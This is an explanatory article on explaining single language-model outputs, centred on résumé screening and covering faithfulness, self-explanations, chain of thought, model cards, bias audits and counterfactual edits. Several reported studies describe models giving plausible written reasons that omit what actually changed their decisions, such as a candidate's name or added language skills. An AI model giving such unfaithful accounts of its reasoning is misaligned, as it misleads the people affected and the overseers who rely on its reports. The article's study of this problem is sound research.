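# Explaining a language model's individual outputs: methods, faithfulness and limits

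## What it means to give a reason for one output

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. After training on very large collections of writing, it can answer questions, summarise documents and assess people, for instance by scoring job applications or recommending whether to grant a loan. An output is the answer, text or decision that the model produces for one input, and explaining an output means saying what caused it. This is a central problem of explainable AI, the field that tries to make the behaviour of complex models understandable to people. Explaining a language model's output is harder than it looks. Anyone can ask the model "why?" and get a fluent reply, but it is difficult to work out what that reply is evidence of.

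Suppose a company uses a language model to screen applications for a software engineering job. A recruiter pastes in the job description and a résumé and asks whether to interview the applicant. The model returns "Reject, because of too little experience." The applicant hears of this and asks why.

### Three questions in one "why?"

A job applicant who asks why a program rejected her may want to know which features of the résumé, the instructions or the circumstances caused it to output "reject". She may be asking whether the facts of her application are good grounds for turning her down. Or she may want to know what would have changed the output, so that she can do better next time.

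The same sentence can be right about one of these and wrong about the others. Suppose a post requires three years of experience and the applicant's résumé shows one. "Too little experience" then supports the rejection well. But if the model responded to something else on the page, the sentence misstates the cause, and two more years of work might not have helped her. If the résumé instead shows four years, in an unusual date format that the model processes as four months, the sentence states the true cause but does not support the rejection, because she has the experience. Finally, suppose she lacks both the experience and a compulsory licence, and either gap is enough for a rejection. The lack of experience is then a good ground for the decision and may well be part of its cause, but filling that gap alone would not change the outcome.

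Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026) found a similar split in résumé screening. In *Can AI Judge You?*, they removed three required qualifications from a résumé for a backend engineering job. The average score MiniMax-M3 gave the résumé fell from 72.0 to 59.5 out of 100. But when they asked the model for a plain yes or no, it shortlisted the applicant every time, with or without the qualifications, even though they would have been excellent reasons for shortlisting.

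A résumé or interview answer that does not show a skill is different from one that shows the skill is missing, and "too little experience" could mean either. *When AI Should Not Decide* (Alsayed, 2026) builds this distinction into a test procedure for automated interviews. The system can make a negative recommendation only if a passage in the candidate's own answer describes deficient practice. If the answer merely omits a required point, the system defers. The study used invented interview answers and AI-assisted reference judgments, so it cannot show that the procedure improves hiring, but the distinction is logical and does not depend on data. It is also a matter of logic that giving the same low score every time shows that a model is consistent, not that the score has grounds.

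The closest real match to the opening case comes from *Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026). The researchers gave the model QwQ-32B a résumé for a mid-level IT job. The model rejected the applicant, and its stated reason was that the job likely required direct IT experience or technical certifications, which she lacked. When the researchers added fluent Spanish and some translation work to the résumé, the model approved her, although the job did not require a second language and she had no more IT experience than before. Her lack of IT experience was a fair reason for rejection, but the decision changed when the researchers added something unrelated to it.

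The approval in this pair mentions her bilingualism, so the new factor was not hidden there. The researchers also ran each version only once, with a setting that lets outputs vary, so this reversal may be due to chance. Across 1,175 résumés, the model approved the Spanish versions 4 percentage points more often, a small difference, but one unlikely to be due to chance. It cited the language as a reason in only about 12% of the reversed cases.

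The direction of such influences is hard to guess from common sense. *Thought Branches* (2025) examined the reasoning text that a model wrote while screening résumés and estimated how much each sentence moved the final answer. A sentence noting that the candidate was bilingual in English and Spanish pushed the answer towards "no". Sentences describing the candidate as overqualified did too, and were among the most common of those that pushed strongly in that direction.

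### How the verdict and the reason get written

A language model generates text in tokens, each a word or part of one. It uses the text so far to compute a probability for every possible next token. The program picks one, appends it to the text and repeats the calculation. Atakishiyev, Babiker and colleagues (2025) note in *Explainability of Large Language Models* that predicting words from their context has been the common theme of language models since the 1980s.

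The model has already produced "reject" by the time it generates "because". It then continues a text that contains a job description, a résumé and a rejection, and a likely continuation is the sort of reason people give when they reject applicants. Nothing in the procedure ensures that this reason describes the computation behind the verdict. Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026) go further in *From Plausible to Actionable*. Following an earlier argument by Sarkar, they hold that the explanation comes from the same process as the answer and has no access to information about that process. Their argument is based on how the model works, and experiments could still find some limited access. Until they do for a given model and task, the fluency of an explanation is no reason to trust it as a causal report.

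Asking a model to give a reason before its decision can change the decision one wanted to understand. The reasoning becomes part of the text from which the model computes its decision, so it can influence the result. This seems to have happened in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, where Karvonen and Marks (2025) had models screen résumés with two kinds of prompt, one that allowed only "Yes" or "No" and one that required a sentence or two of reasoning before the answer. With a description of Meta's company culture in the prompt, three commercial models favoured Black over white candidates by 6 to 9 percentage points when they answered in one word, and showed no measurable gap when they reasoned first. The gap returned when the prompt also told the models to be highly selective.

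The same prompt can also produce different answers by chance. A setting called temperature controls how much randomness enters the choice of each token. At temperature zero the program should always choose the most likely token, but answers can still differ between calls, so Roy and colleagues called each model twenty times per résumé. Pagan, Ebling and colleagues (2026), in *AI evaluators favor job applications written by certain AI models*, scored every application four times and found an average spread of half a point or less on a ten-point scale. For an applicant near the cut-off, a difference that size is enough to change the verdict. The wording of the explanation can also vary between runs, so a reason given in one run may not account for the verdict in the next.

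### Faithfulness and plausibility

The standard vocabulary for judging explanations comes from *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020). Plausibility is how convincing an explanation is to people, and faithfulness is how accurately it reflects the model's reasoning process. Jacovi and Goldberg give the example of a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation that the judge believes shows how the model reached it. An explanation that is plausible but unfaithful may then be the worst case, because the judge has no cue to distrust it.

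An explanation can also be useful without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights input words as the supposed basis for each prediction. It highlights random meaningful words when the prediction is correct and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users soon do better with the highlights than without them, because sensible-looking highlights accompany correct answers, even though none of the highlights show what the model relied on. They conclude that people cannot judge faithfulness by reading an explanation, which means it has to be tested with experiments on the model.

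Karvonen and Marks give an example of explanations that are plausible but unfaithful. They gave Claude 4 Sonnet the same résumé twice, once under the name Tamika Williams with female pronouns and once under the name Todd Baker with male ones, and told the model that only 20 of more than 200 applicants could get an interview. The model accepted Williams, with the explanation that her background was in government and the military but her core IT skills were transferable. It rejected Baker for reasons that included his primarily government and military experience and his lack of experience at modern technology companies.

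Most readers would accept either text on its own, but the two cannot both be complete, because whatever Baker lacked, Williams lacked too. The missing company experience may have counted against both candidates, but it cannot explain why their outcomes differed. This one pair could be due to chance, as with the Spanish speaker, but in the setting where the researchers looked for such reversals, the model interviewed Black and female candidates 10 to 11 percentage points more often. Its reasoning did not mention race or gender for any of the 63 résumés whose outcome changed with the name.

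The opposite failure, an explanation that is faithful but convinces nobody, gets less attention. Roy and colleagues gave four models two résumés at a time and asked for the stronger candidate. All four picked the stronger résumé significantly more often when it came second, and two were more likely to pick the weaker résumé than the stronger one when the weaker came second. For some of the losing applicants, a faithful explanation would have to include the fact that their résumé came first, which no employer would give as a reason in a rejection letter.

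Experiments by Pagan and colleagues supply another such explanation. They had eleven language models write cover letters for the same candidates and nine models score the results. When the scoring models saw only the letter, those written by Llama-3.1-8B, a model small enough to run on a laptop, scored about half a point below the average for the same candidate, while those by Gemini 3.5 Flash scored nearly half a point above it. When the scoring models also saw the CV, the largest average advantage shrank to 0.12 points. An applicant's choice of program might truly be part of why she fell below the cutoff, even though it has no bearing on whether she can do the job.

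A reader might well believe either of these explanations as an account of what the machine did, but neither justifies the result. A justification gives reasons in support of an output, whether or not those reasons brought it about, so "too little experience" can be both a sound justification and a false explanation. People's justifications can also differ from the causes of their decisions, which is partly why some writers hold that a decision can be justified without any causal account of it. Herrewijnen and colleagues suggest that people who use a model to help them decide should read the reasons it writes as arguments to weigh. The recruiter would then check whether the applicant has too little experience for the post, but would learn nothing about how the model reached its verdict.

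What exactly must an explanation get right to be faithful? Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, set out four conditions for the reasoning that a model writes out:

- The stated reasons must be relevant. If one can replace a reason with its opposite and still get the same answer, the reason was idle.
- The answer must depend on the stated reasons and not on some unmentioned factor.
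- The account must include every critical cause, though it need not list every internal step.
- The reasoning must be sound by the standards of the task, such as logic or law.

They waver on the last condition, first saying it is not strictly required and then listing it among conditions that are jointly necessary. The condition is better left out. In the case of the misread dates, "too little experience" was a mistake, but it was also what produced the rejection, so an explanation that left out the mistake would be less faithful. Herrewijnen and colleagues also allow that an incorrect output can have a faithful explanation.

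Faithfulness is also a matter of degree. An explanation short enough to read leaves out most of what happened in the network, so any method's explanations will differ from the actual process on some inputs, as Jacovi and Goldberg argue. They propose asking how faithful a method is for a given model, task or kind of input, and whether that is enough for the intended purpose. The text about Baker may have been partly faithful, but it left out what someone checking for discrimination needed to know.

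### One output or the whole model

A local explanation concerns one output, while a global description concerns the model as a whole or its average behavior. The global statement "This model tends to prefer the résumé it sees second" does not establish the local claim "This applicant lost because her résumé came first", since many applicants shown first would have lost in either position. The Spanish result is limited in the same way. A gain of 4 percentage points over 1,175 résumés is about 47 extra approvals, a net figure that can hide reversals in both directions. It is good evidence that the language affected some decisions, but to find out whether it affected a particular applicant, one would have to change her own résumé and run it enough times to tell an effect from noise.

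Local explanations take very different forms. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) shows three for a single fact-checking verdict: highlighted words in the input, a short free-text rationale and a chain of reasoning steps. There are four main ways to get a local explanation, grouped by where the explanation comes from.

- **Asking.** The user prompts the model to explain its answer, and the result is a self-explanation.
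- **Reading the reasoning.** Many models write out intermediate steps before they answer, a text known as the chain of thought, and a reader can take those steps as the route to the answer.
- **Attribution.** A separate calculation assigns shares of responsibility for the output to parts of the prompt, to sources or to training documents, for example by deleting a word and measuring how the output shifts.
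- **Inspecting internals.** Researchers trace which components of the network were active for this input and intervene on them to see what follows. Atakishiyev and colleagues class work on internal mechanisms apart from local explanation, because much of it aims at how a model works in general, but a trace made for a single prompt is an account of a single output.

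## What dataset documentation, fine-tuning and bias audits leave unexplained

Suppose the company answers the rejected software engineer by sending her a description of the model's training data, the developer's test results and a bias audit of the screening tool. It adds that the developer has since fine-tuned the model to treat applicants more fairly. Even if all of this were accurate, she still would not know why the model rejected her.

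Documentation and audits are global transparency measures, which describe a dataset, a model or its average behaviour. Data curation and fine-tuning change a model rather than describe it, but a company may well cite them in reply to the same complaint.

| Measure | What goes in | What comes out | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Datasheet | The dataset creators' answers to a set of questions | A description of one dataset | What is in this data, and what is it suitable for? |
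| Model card | Test results and the developer's account of the model | A short document about one model | What is the model for, and how well does it work for different groups? |
| Public summary of training content | The developer's records of its data sources | A published overview of those sources | Where did the training data come from? |
| Data curation | Possible training data | A dataset with examples removed, added or rebalanced | What should the model learn from? |
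| Fine-tuning | A trained model and further examples | A model with altered parameters | How can the developer make a behaviour more or less common? |
| Bias audit | Many decisions, with each applicant's group | Selection rates and their ratios | Does the tool select some groups less often? |

### Datasheets and model cards

In the electronics industry, every component comes with a datasheet that gives its operating characteristics, test results and recommended uses. In *Datasheets for Datasets*, Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues (2018) proposed the same for the data used to train and test models. A dataset's creators answer questions about why they made it, what it contains, how they collected, cleaned and labelled it, what it should be used for, and how they will distribute and maintain it. The questions include who funded the work, whether the dataset identifies subpopulations and how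 large each one is, and whether the people in it consented. The creators have to answer by hand, because one aim is to make them think about these things before they collect any data.

If a datasheet showed that most of the résumés in a hiring dataset came from men, the applicant would have some reason to suspect that a model trained on it favours men. Gebru and colleagues mention that Amazon cancelled an automated hiring system because it amplified the gender biases of the technology industry. But the datasheet would not show how the model treated her résumé. Gebru and colleagues make a similar point about electronics, where a system's behaviour may be far removed from the role of any one component. They also warn that a datasheet does not prove what a dataset contains.

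Model cards do a similar job for the trained model. In *Model Cards for Model Reporting*, Mitchell, Wu and colleagues (2018) proposed a one- or two-page document giving the model's intended uses, the uses to avoid, the test data and the results. They wanted developers to break the results down by group, because overall accuracy can hide failures. They cite Joy Buolamwini, a graduate student who found that commercial face recognition systems failed to detect her face and then helped show that such systems made more errors on darker-skinned women.

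Mitchell and colleagues hoped that people affected by a model could use its model card to pursue remedies, and sometimes they could. If a card showed that a hiring model rejected qualified women more often than qualified men, a rejected woman would have good grounds to ask for a review. She still would not know whether her sex had changed the model's decision in her case.

A card for a general-purpose language model is also limited because the developer tests the model with the developer's own prompts. The recruiter's verdict depends on the job description, résumé and instructions as well as the model. The racial gap that Karvonen and Marks measured appeared and disappeared as the wording of the prompt changed, so a card with results for one prompt could be misleading about another.

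### The European Union's summary of training content

Article 53(1)(d) of the EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content, to help people, especially copyright holders, exercise their legal rights. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) requires developers to give general information about the model, list their main data sources, and describe how they respected copyright and removed illegal content. They must also name the top 10% of internet domains they scraped, ranked by the amount of content taken. Smaller companies can name the top 5% or the top 1,000.

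On the EU's form, developers don't have to list individual works or give the proportions in which they mixed their sources, and they report the amount of data only within very broad ranges. The EU's AI Office can check whether a developer filled in the form correctly, but it does not check whether the developer used a specific work.

The applicant might learn from such a summary that the developer had scraped a recruitment website, but not how much that site contributed to the model or whether it affected her result. Linking one output to particular training documents requires separate calculations on the model itself.

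The mandatory parts of the summary also leave out input the model receives during use, unless the model keeps learning from it. In her case, they leave out the résumé, the job description and the recruiter's instructions, which are the first places to look for a cause. According to a footnote in the notice, such material may influence outputs significantly, and developers may disclose it voluntarily.

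Publication has been slow. In January 2026, *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) found only five documents to assess, and none from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, Mistral or xAI. The leading developers still had not published any in March, according to *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026). Voluntary documentation is often missing too. Blankvoort and colleagues cite an analysis in which only 44.2% of models on Hugging Face, a large site for sharing models, had a model card.

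They graded the five documents with 242 checks. The summary for Apertus, a family of open models from the Swiss AI Initiative, got an A for transparency and an A+ for usefulness. A document for Microsoft's Phi-4 got a D and an F, although Microsoft had not labelled it as the summary the law requires. The grades measure how well a document serves people with an interest in the training data. Even the Apertus summary would not help an applicant turned down by a tool built on Apertus find out why.

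California has had a similar law, AB 2013, since January 2026. Mondaq's *California's AB 2013 Takes Effect* lists the 12 categories of information the law requires, including the sources of the datasets and whether they contain personal information. An illustrator might learn a dataset's name and when it was collected, but the law does not expressly require a searchable list of works (Popular AI, 2026, *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*). Orr (2026), in *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide*, objects more broadly that these laws leave hidden the practices, standards and rationales that shape AI systems. The laws therefore don't reveal even a developer's reasons for its own choices, which would be far easier to write down than the causes of an output.

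### Data curation and fine-tuning

Data curation means choosing, filtering and rebalancing the examples from which a model learns. In *Bridging Fairness and Explainability*, Wang, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025) show that the results can be mixed. They trained BERT, a small language model from 2018, to label online comments as toxic or not. For one version, they used counterfactual training examples, which are copies of comments in which words for one racial group are replaced with words for another.

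They then swapped the group words in test comments and measured how much BERT's probabilities changed. With the new data, the average change fell from 3.17 to 0.50 percentage points, so the model had become much less sensitive to those words. But it became less fair by another measure, because the gap between the racial groups in the share of toxic comments that the model missed grew from 10.04 to 18.45 points. Neither figure explains why the model called a particular comment toxic.

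Fine-tuning continues the training of an existing model on a smaller set of examples. Most often, each example pairs a prompt with the output the developer wants. The training program calculates a penalty, usually −log *p*, where *p* is the model's probability for the wanted output. The penalty is about 1.6 when *p* is 0.2 and about 0.2 when *p* is 0.8. The program lowers the penalty by making small changes to the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its calculations. After many examples, the wanted behaviour becomes more common, including on prompts that resemble the examples.

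The fine-tuning penalty depends only on how probable the wanted output is, not on how the model arrives at it. For example, a developer might fine-tune a screening model until it accepts women as often as men. The new model may have stopped responding to names, or it may still mark down women's names but offset this by giving extra credit for a degree that more women than men hold. The acceptance rates would be the same in both cases, but a woman without that degree would be worse off in the second.

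If a model reliably accepts a résumé before fine-tuning and reliably rejects it afterward, with the same prompt and settings, then the fine-tuning caused the change. But this doesn't explain what in the résumé the fine-tuned model responded to, which is what the applicant was asking.

### Bias audits

New York City's Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, bars employers from using certain automated hiring tools unless an independent auditor has tested the tool for bias within the past year and a summary of the results is public. The audit's main figure is the impact ratio, which is a group's selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group. The law sets no minimum ratio, but federal guidelines from 1978 introduced a rule of thumb that treats a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign.

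If the tool selects 40 of 100 applicants from group A and 38 of 100 from group B, the impact ratio is 0.38/0.40 = 0.95. With groups of this size, the difference between the two rates has a standard error of about 7 percentage points, so a true gap much larger than 2 points could easily produce the same reassuring ratio.

Suppose the tool rejected a woman in group B who has two years of experience and no degree. One model might reject everyone with less than three years of experience, and another might reject everyone without a degree. If the applicants with at least three years of experience are exactly those with a degree, both models select the same 78 people. An auditor can't distinguish the models from these outcomes, however finely the auditor divides the groups. But the models reject her for different reasons. If she had one more year of experience, the first model would select her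 and the second would still reject her.

A good ratio does not even show that her group played no part in the decision. A tool could mark group B down for engineering jobs and up for clerical ones, and the totals would balance. A bad ratio does not show that bias decided her case, either. Suppose the tool selected only 10 people from group B. If the groups were equally qualified, and bias only ever counted against group B, then 30 people missed an interview because of bias. The other 60 would have been rejected anyway, and the applicant cannot learn from the audit whether she was one of the 30.

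The result also depends on what the auditor measures. When Wang and colleagues trained BERT without the counterfactual examples, its accuracy on comments about Black and white people differed by just 2 percentage points. An auditor who looked only at accuracy would have missed the 10-point gap in the share of toxic comments that the model failed to catch. Selection rates do not measure accuracy at all, since they do not depend on whether the people selected were qualified.

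### Patterns that no single explanation can show

Audits can reveal things that individual explanations cannot. Mitchell and colleagues recount the case of Emma DeGraffenreid, who joined a failed 1976 lawsuit accusing General Motors of discriminating against Black women. The judges noted that the company hired many women as secretaries and many Black people for factory jobs. But the secretaries were all white and the Black factory workers were all men, so Black women had no chance of a job.

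An audit that looks at sex and race separately can miss this. In a hypothetical example, an employer gets 100 applications each from Black women, white women, Black men and white men, and hires 40 white women, 40 Black men and nobody else. The hiring rate is 40 in 200 for women, for men, for Black applicants and for white applicants. The impact ratios for sex and race are therefore both a perfect 1.00, while the ratio for Black women is zero. New York's rules would catch this because they require auditors to report results for combinations of sex and race as well as for each one separately.

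A rejected Black woman could not have discovered the pattern from her own rejection letter. The letter might have given an ordinary reason, such as a lack of experience, which might have been a fair description of her application. Likewise, the bias in the language models that Karvonen and Marks tested showed up only in a comparison across many résumés, because the models' written reasoning did not mention it.

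### Using explanations to look for bias

If single explanations miss patterns and audits miss individual causes, combining them might help. Wang and colleagues tested whether explanations of individual outputs can help find unfair ones. They used 16 variants of input-based explanation, which attributes an output to the words of the input. One variant, occlusion, deletes words. They tested these on five models and two collections of online comments that mention race, gender or religion.

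For each comment, they compared the score of the word that identified a group with the comment's "individual unfairness", the amount by which the model's probability changed when they swapped that group for another. On comments about race, the best correlation was 0.66 for BERT and 0.32 for Qwen3-4B, a small modern language model. A correlation of 0.32 means the score accounts for about a tenth of the variation in unfairness. The choice of method mattered a great deal, since KernelSHAP, a well-known alternative, reached 0.21 for BERT and 0.02 for Qwen3-4B. The methods that did best on standard tests of faithfulness were not reliably the best at finding bias.

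There is some circularity here, because removing a group word and replacing it are similar operations, so occlusion scores should be related to the effect of a swap. But even weak scores can be better than asking the model. When the researchers asked Qwen3-4B whether racial stereotypes had influenced its previous answer, it answered yes for 86 of 4,000 predictions. Swapping the racial group changed those 86 by an average of only 0.07 percentage points, compared with 2.59 for the rest. When the researchers instead split the predictions in half by an input-based score, the average change was 5.02 points in the high-scoring half and 0.09 in the low-scoring half.

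Explanations were much less useful for choosing the fairest model. The researchers compared seven versions of each BERT-type model and four ways of prompting each of the newer ones. They ranked the versions by how strongly the explanations pointed to group words in a few hundred comments. As a baseline, they swapped the group words in those comments and averaged the change in the output. No explanation method consistently matched the baseline, which ranked the newer models perfectly. The researchers suggest that measures to reduce bias also change how the explanation scores behave, which makes scores from different versions hard to compare. Measuring unfairness directly is therefore a better way to choose between models, and it often takes less computation.

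They also trained models with a penalty whenever the explanation scores pointed to group words. This often reduced unfairness with little loss of accuracy. A model trained this way might still be as biased as before, even though its explanations no longer show it. After such training, occlusion scores were still good at finding unfair outputs, but scores based on attention, which the model uses to weigh words against one another, became substantially worse at it.

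All of this concerns comments that name a group explicitly. But a résumé often indicates race or sex only through a name, a club or a school, so someone checking it would first have to decide which words to examine.

### Auditing the explanations themselves

Bias audits can also examine explanations. In *Explanation Fairness in Large Language Models*, Veldanda (2026) tested whether models justify the same decision differently for different people. He wrote 80 scenarios, 20 each in hiring, medical triage, credit and legal judgment. Each had two versions that differed only in a demographic detail such as the person's name. Five models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet, responded to both versions, which gave 400 pairs of texts. The prompt stated the decision and the model only had to explain it, so the texts justify decisions that the models had not made. The study therefore cannot show whether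 a model would report its own reasons faithfully.

Veldanda compared the texts on eight measures, including length, tone, hedging and reading level, and found statistically significant differences on all of them. The average pair differed by 30 words and by two school grades in reading level. Effect sizes, in Cohen's *d* (here the average gap divided by the standard deviation of the gaps), ranged from 0.46 for length to 0.86 for reading level. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.8 is large. Qwen3 32B's texts differed most in length, by 74 words on average. It occasionally wrote fewer than ten words about one person and several paragraphs about another in the same situation.

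These results are weak evidence of bias. Veldanda measured the absolute size of each gap and tested whether the typical gap was greater than zero. An absolute gap can never be negative, so any two texts that differ count towards a positive result. The effect sizes have the same problem. If the differences were pure noise, following a bell curve centred on zero, the same calculation would give a *d* of about 1.3. The study needed a control, such as pairs of names from the same group, to show how much the wording changes when the group does not.

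The differences with a direction are more informative, because noise should favour neither group. Of the 25 that Veldanda reports, 4 are significant, whereas chance would produce one or two. Women got justifications that were on average 17 words longer than men's and gave more distinct reasons. Muslims got fewer distinct reasons than Christians, and the text had a slightly higher reading level, but this comparison used only eight scenarios. None of the differences between white people and racial minorities was significant.

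Veldanda also tried instructing the two models with the largest gaps either to ignore personal characteristics or to give everyone equally detailed and respectful explanations. Neither instruction significantly reduced the gaps in length, tone, hedging or reading level. Under the first, Qwen3's average gap in length rose from 74 to 101 words, though the increase could be due to chance. He suggests that the differences may come from training, in which case a prompt could not remove them. But if much of the gap is just the ordinary effect of changing a name, an instruction to be fair probably would not remove it either.

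Veldanda also asked the models to justify the opposite decision for each person, and measured how much the justification changed. The instructions did reduce the gap between groups on this measure, by 78 to 95%. He points out that the models may have begun to tie their reasons to the decision equally well for everyone, or to give everyone the same generic text.

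## Asking the model to explain its answer

The recruiter could skip the documents and audits and ask the model why it rejected the software engineer. This takes no technical skill or access to the model's internals, and the reply arrives in seconds. The form of the reply depends on how the recruiter words the question.

### Five ways to ask

These prompts and replies are invented, but they show the main forms of self-explanation as they might appear in her case.

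| Form | Prompt | Reply |
|---|---|---|
| Answer, then explain | "You answered no. Why?" | "She has one year of experience, and the job requires three." |
| Explain, then answer | "Assess her experience and skills, then answer yes or no." | "The job requires three years of experience and she has one. No." |
| List the important words | "List the words in the résumé that caused your answer." | "junior, internship, 2025" |
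| Counterfactual | "Make the smallest change to the résumé that would turn your answer into a yes." | The same résumé, with "one year" changed to "three years" |
| Contrastive | "You chose another applicant over her. What was missing from her résumé?" | "It does not mention any work with databases." |

When the explanation comes before the answer, it is a chain of thought, which raises questions of its own.

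A list of words is short, but it leaves out how the words combine. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues, 2026) gives a sample exchange in which the model calls the review "The movie was dull, predictable, and failed to engage the audience" negative and lists "dull, predictable, failed, engage" as the words responsible. But "engage" would be praise in most reviews, and it counts against this film only because it follows "failed to."

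Counterfactual and contrastive explanations are easier to check than general reasons. If the explanation for rejecting a job applicant is that three years of experience would have changed the model's answer, the recruiter can edit the résumé and run the model again. "She has too little experience" is vaguer, because it doesn't specify how much would be enough, or whether more experience alone would have got her an interview.

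### From human-written reasons to prompts

Before models could follow instructions, researchers had to train them to write explanations, using examples written by people. For *e-SNLI*, Camburu, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2018) started with 570,000 pairs of sentences, each labelled to show whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. They paid online workers to explain the labels. One worker explained that "An adult dressed in black holds a stick" contradicts "An adult is walking away, empty-handed" because holding a stick "implies using hands".

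The workers saw the correct label before they wrote, so they were justifying someone else's choice. A model trained on their explanations learns what a good reason for a label looks like, but it can't learn from them how it reaches its own answers, because the workers knew nothing about the model.

Camburu and colleagues compared models that explain a label after choosing it with models that write the explanation first. A model that chose the label first got 84% of the labels right, but only 35% of its explanations were correct in a sample of 80 test examples that it had labelled correctly. For the opposite order, one network wrote an explanation and a second chose a label after reading only that explanation. This pair got 82% of the labels right, and 50% of its explanations were correct, or 64% with an improved design. The models differed in more than the order, since the researchers picked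 the first model for its labels and the others for their explanations.

In the two-network design, the explanation determines the label because it is the second network's only input. But a reader doesn't know what made the first network write that explanation.

The researchers also argued that a correct explanation is evidence that the network processed both sentences. A network can guess many of these labels from the second sentence alone, since words like "nobody" and "sleeping" mostly appear in contradictions. When they gave a network only the second sentence, it got 66 of 100 labels right but scored only about 7 out of 100 for its explanations. A correct explanation is weaker evidence that the network used both sentences to choose the label, because it could guess the label from the second sentence and then use both to write the explanation.

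In *Explain Yourself! Leveraging Language Models for Commonsense Reasoning*, Rajani, McCann and colleagues (2019) collected similar explanations for everyday multiple-choice questions, such as what people are trying to do when they eat a hamburger with friends. They trained GPT, an early language model from OpenAI, to write explanations, and BERT to choose the answers. They called GPT's output "reasoning" when its input ended with the answer options and the words "commonsense says", and "rationalization" when its input ended with the chosen answer and the word "because".

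BERT's accuracy rose from 64% to 73% when it could read reasoning that GPT had written without having the answer. GPT also wrote explanations when it already had the answer. Rajani and colleagues called these rationalizations and did not count them as reasoning, though they thought such texts made the model easier to understand. A recruiter who gets a verdict from a chatbot and then asks "why?" receives a rationalization in this sense.

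Current models need only an instruction to explain an answer. Human explanations are slow and expensive to collect, so researchers often prompt a model to write them. In *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?*, Dhaini, Dejl and colleagues (2026) created worked examples this way and put them in prompts to help models answer further questions. They chose questions that a model had got wrong and asked the same model to explain the correct answers. On average, these explanations made better examples than the model's explanations of its own wrong answers. However, the explanations of correct answers can't describe how the model reached those answers, because it had given different ones.

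### Why the explanation need not report the cause

Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (2026), in *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*, describe the procedure with two equations. Slightly simplified, they are:

Y = f(X, U)

Z = g(X, Y, U′)

Here X is the prompt, Y is the decision and Z is the explanation. U and U′ are unobserved influences, such as tendencies the model learned in training and randomness in its choice of words. The function f produces the decision and g produces the explanation.

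The inputs to g include the prompt and the decision, but not the steps by which f got from one to the other. The two screening models in the discussion of bias audits rejected the same woman, one for her lack of experience and the other for her lack of a degree. If the models had the same g and U′, they would give her the same explanation, because X and Y are also the same. If that explanation were "too little experience", it would be true only of the first model.

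In a real language model, f and g use the same parameters, so when the model explains an answer, it may be able to use some of what it computed to reach that answer. But according to *What Would Falsify It?* (2026), nothing guarantees that it does.

Cheah and colleagues worry that hidden influences can also shape the explanation directly. For example, a model might have learned to give respectable reasons whatever caused its answer. They imagine asking a model why Jordan stayed late to finish a colleague's report, and the model answers that Jordan wanted to be helpful. When they add the word "secretly", the model instead answers that Jordan wanted to take credit. A faithful explanation of the new answer would mention the secrecy. If the model still wrote about a generous colleague, its explanation would be unrelated to its new answer.

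Even then, it would be unclear what had gone wrong inside the model. As *What Would Falsify It?* points out, the model might not have used the extra word when it wrote the explanation, or it might have used the word without mentioning it, and the text would look the same in either case.

### Asking for the smallest change

*LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (Mayne, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) tested counterfactual self-explanations on tasks with few enough possible inputs to check them all. In one task, a model read a person's age and education and predicted whether the person earned more than $50,000 a year. The researchers collected the model's prediction for all 1,920 combinations of 80 ages and 24 education levels, so they knew exactly which changes would reverse a prediction. In the other two tasks, the model used four facts to predict whether a house cost more than $1.5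 million or whether a patient had heart disease.

They asked seven models, including GPT-4.1 and OpenAI's o3, to revise each case so that the prediction would have been the opposite. A revision was valid if the model reversed its prediction when it saw the revised case in a fresh conversation. It was minimal if no smaller revision would have worked. To measure the size of a revision, the researchers divided the change in each feature by that feature's range and took the average:

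d(x, x′) = (1/p) × Σ |xₖ − x′ₖ| / rangeₖ

Here p is the number of features. If ages range from 17 to 96, changing a person's age from 30 to 50 and leaving education unchanged gives a distance of ½ × 20/79, or about 0.13.

When the researchers asked only for a revision, 97% of the revisions in the income task were valid, averaged across models, but they were much larger than necessary. All of o3's revisions worked in all three tasks, yet they exceeded the smallest effective change by an average of 0.16 for income, 0.42 for house prices and 0.50 for heart disease, on a scale where 1 is the greatest possible distance. To raise a house's price above $1.5 million, o3 proposed the biggest house in the dataset 46% of the time, with 10,000 square feet and the maximum number of bedrooms, bathrooms and floors. Similarly, it may be true that the software engineer would have got an interview if she had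 a doctorate and thirty years of experience, but telling her so doesn't show her what she was missing.

When the researchers asked for the smallest change that would work, average validity in the income task fell from 97% to 36% because the models now changed too little. An applicant who followed such advice would usually be turned down again. The revisions that did work were close to minimal, partly because only cases already near the dividing line could flip with such small changes. Across all models and tasks, the models found the exact smallest change 3% of the time with the first prompt and 15% with the second.

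The failures do not seem to come from unstable predictions. The researchers reworded the income question 50 times for Llama 3.3 70B, and 91% of its failed revisions failed under every wording. Arithmetic is not the whole problem either, since o3 picked the closest of four houses correctly in all 1,000 trials. A better clue is that a DeepSeek model, in 30 reasoning texts, never explicitly tried to predict its own answer and often wrote as if some other model were making the decision. But when the researchers told it to predict its own answers before settling on a revision, validity in the house task rose only from 21% to 23%.

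These models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better. The tasks are also artificial, but they have only two to four features, so they should be easier than assessing a résumé.

Kalyvas and colleagues got more encouraging results with ordinary text. They asked ten models with 1 to 72 billion parameters to edit film reviews and pairs of sentences from e-SNLI so that the models' own classifications would change. Larger models did much better. On film reviews, the smallest Llama model's edits reversed its classification 4% of the time and the largest Llama model's edits did so 89% of the time, averaged over three ways of prompting. The rate rose by about 12 percentage points with each doubling in size.

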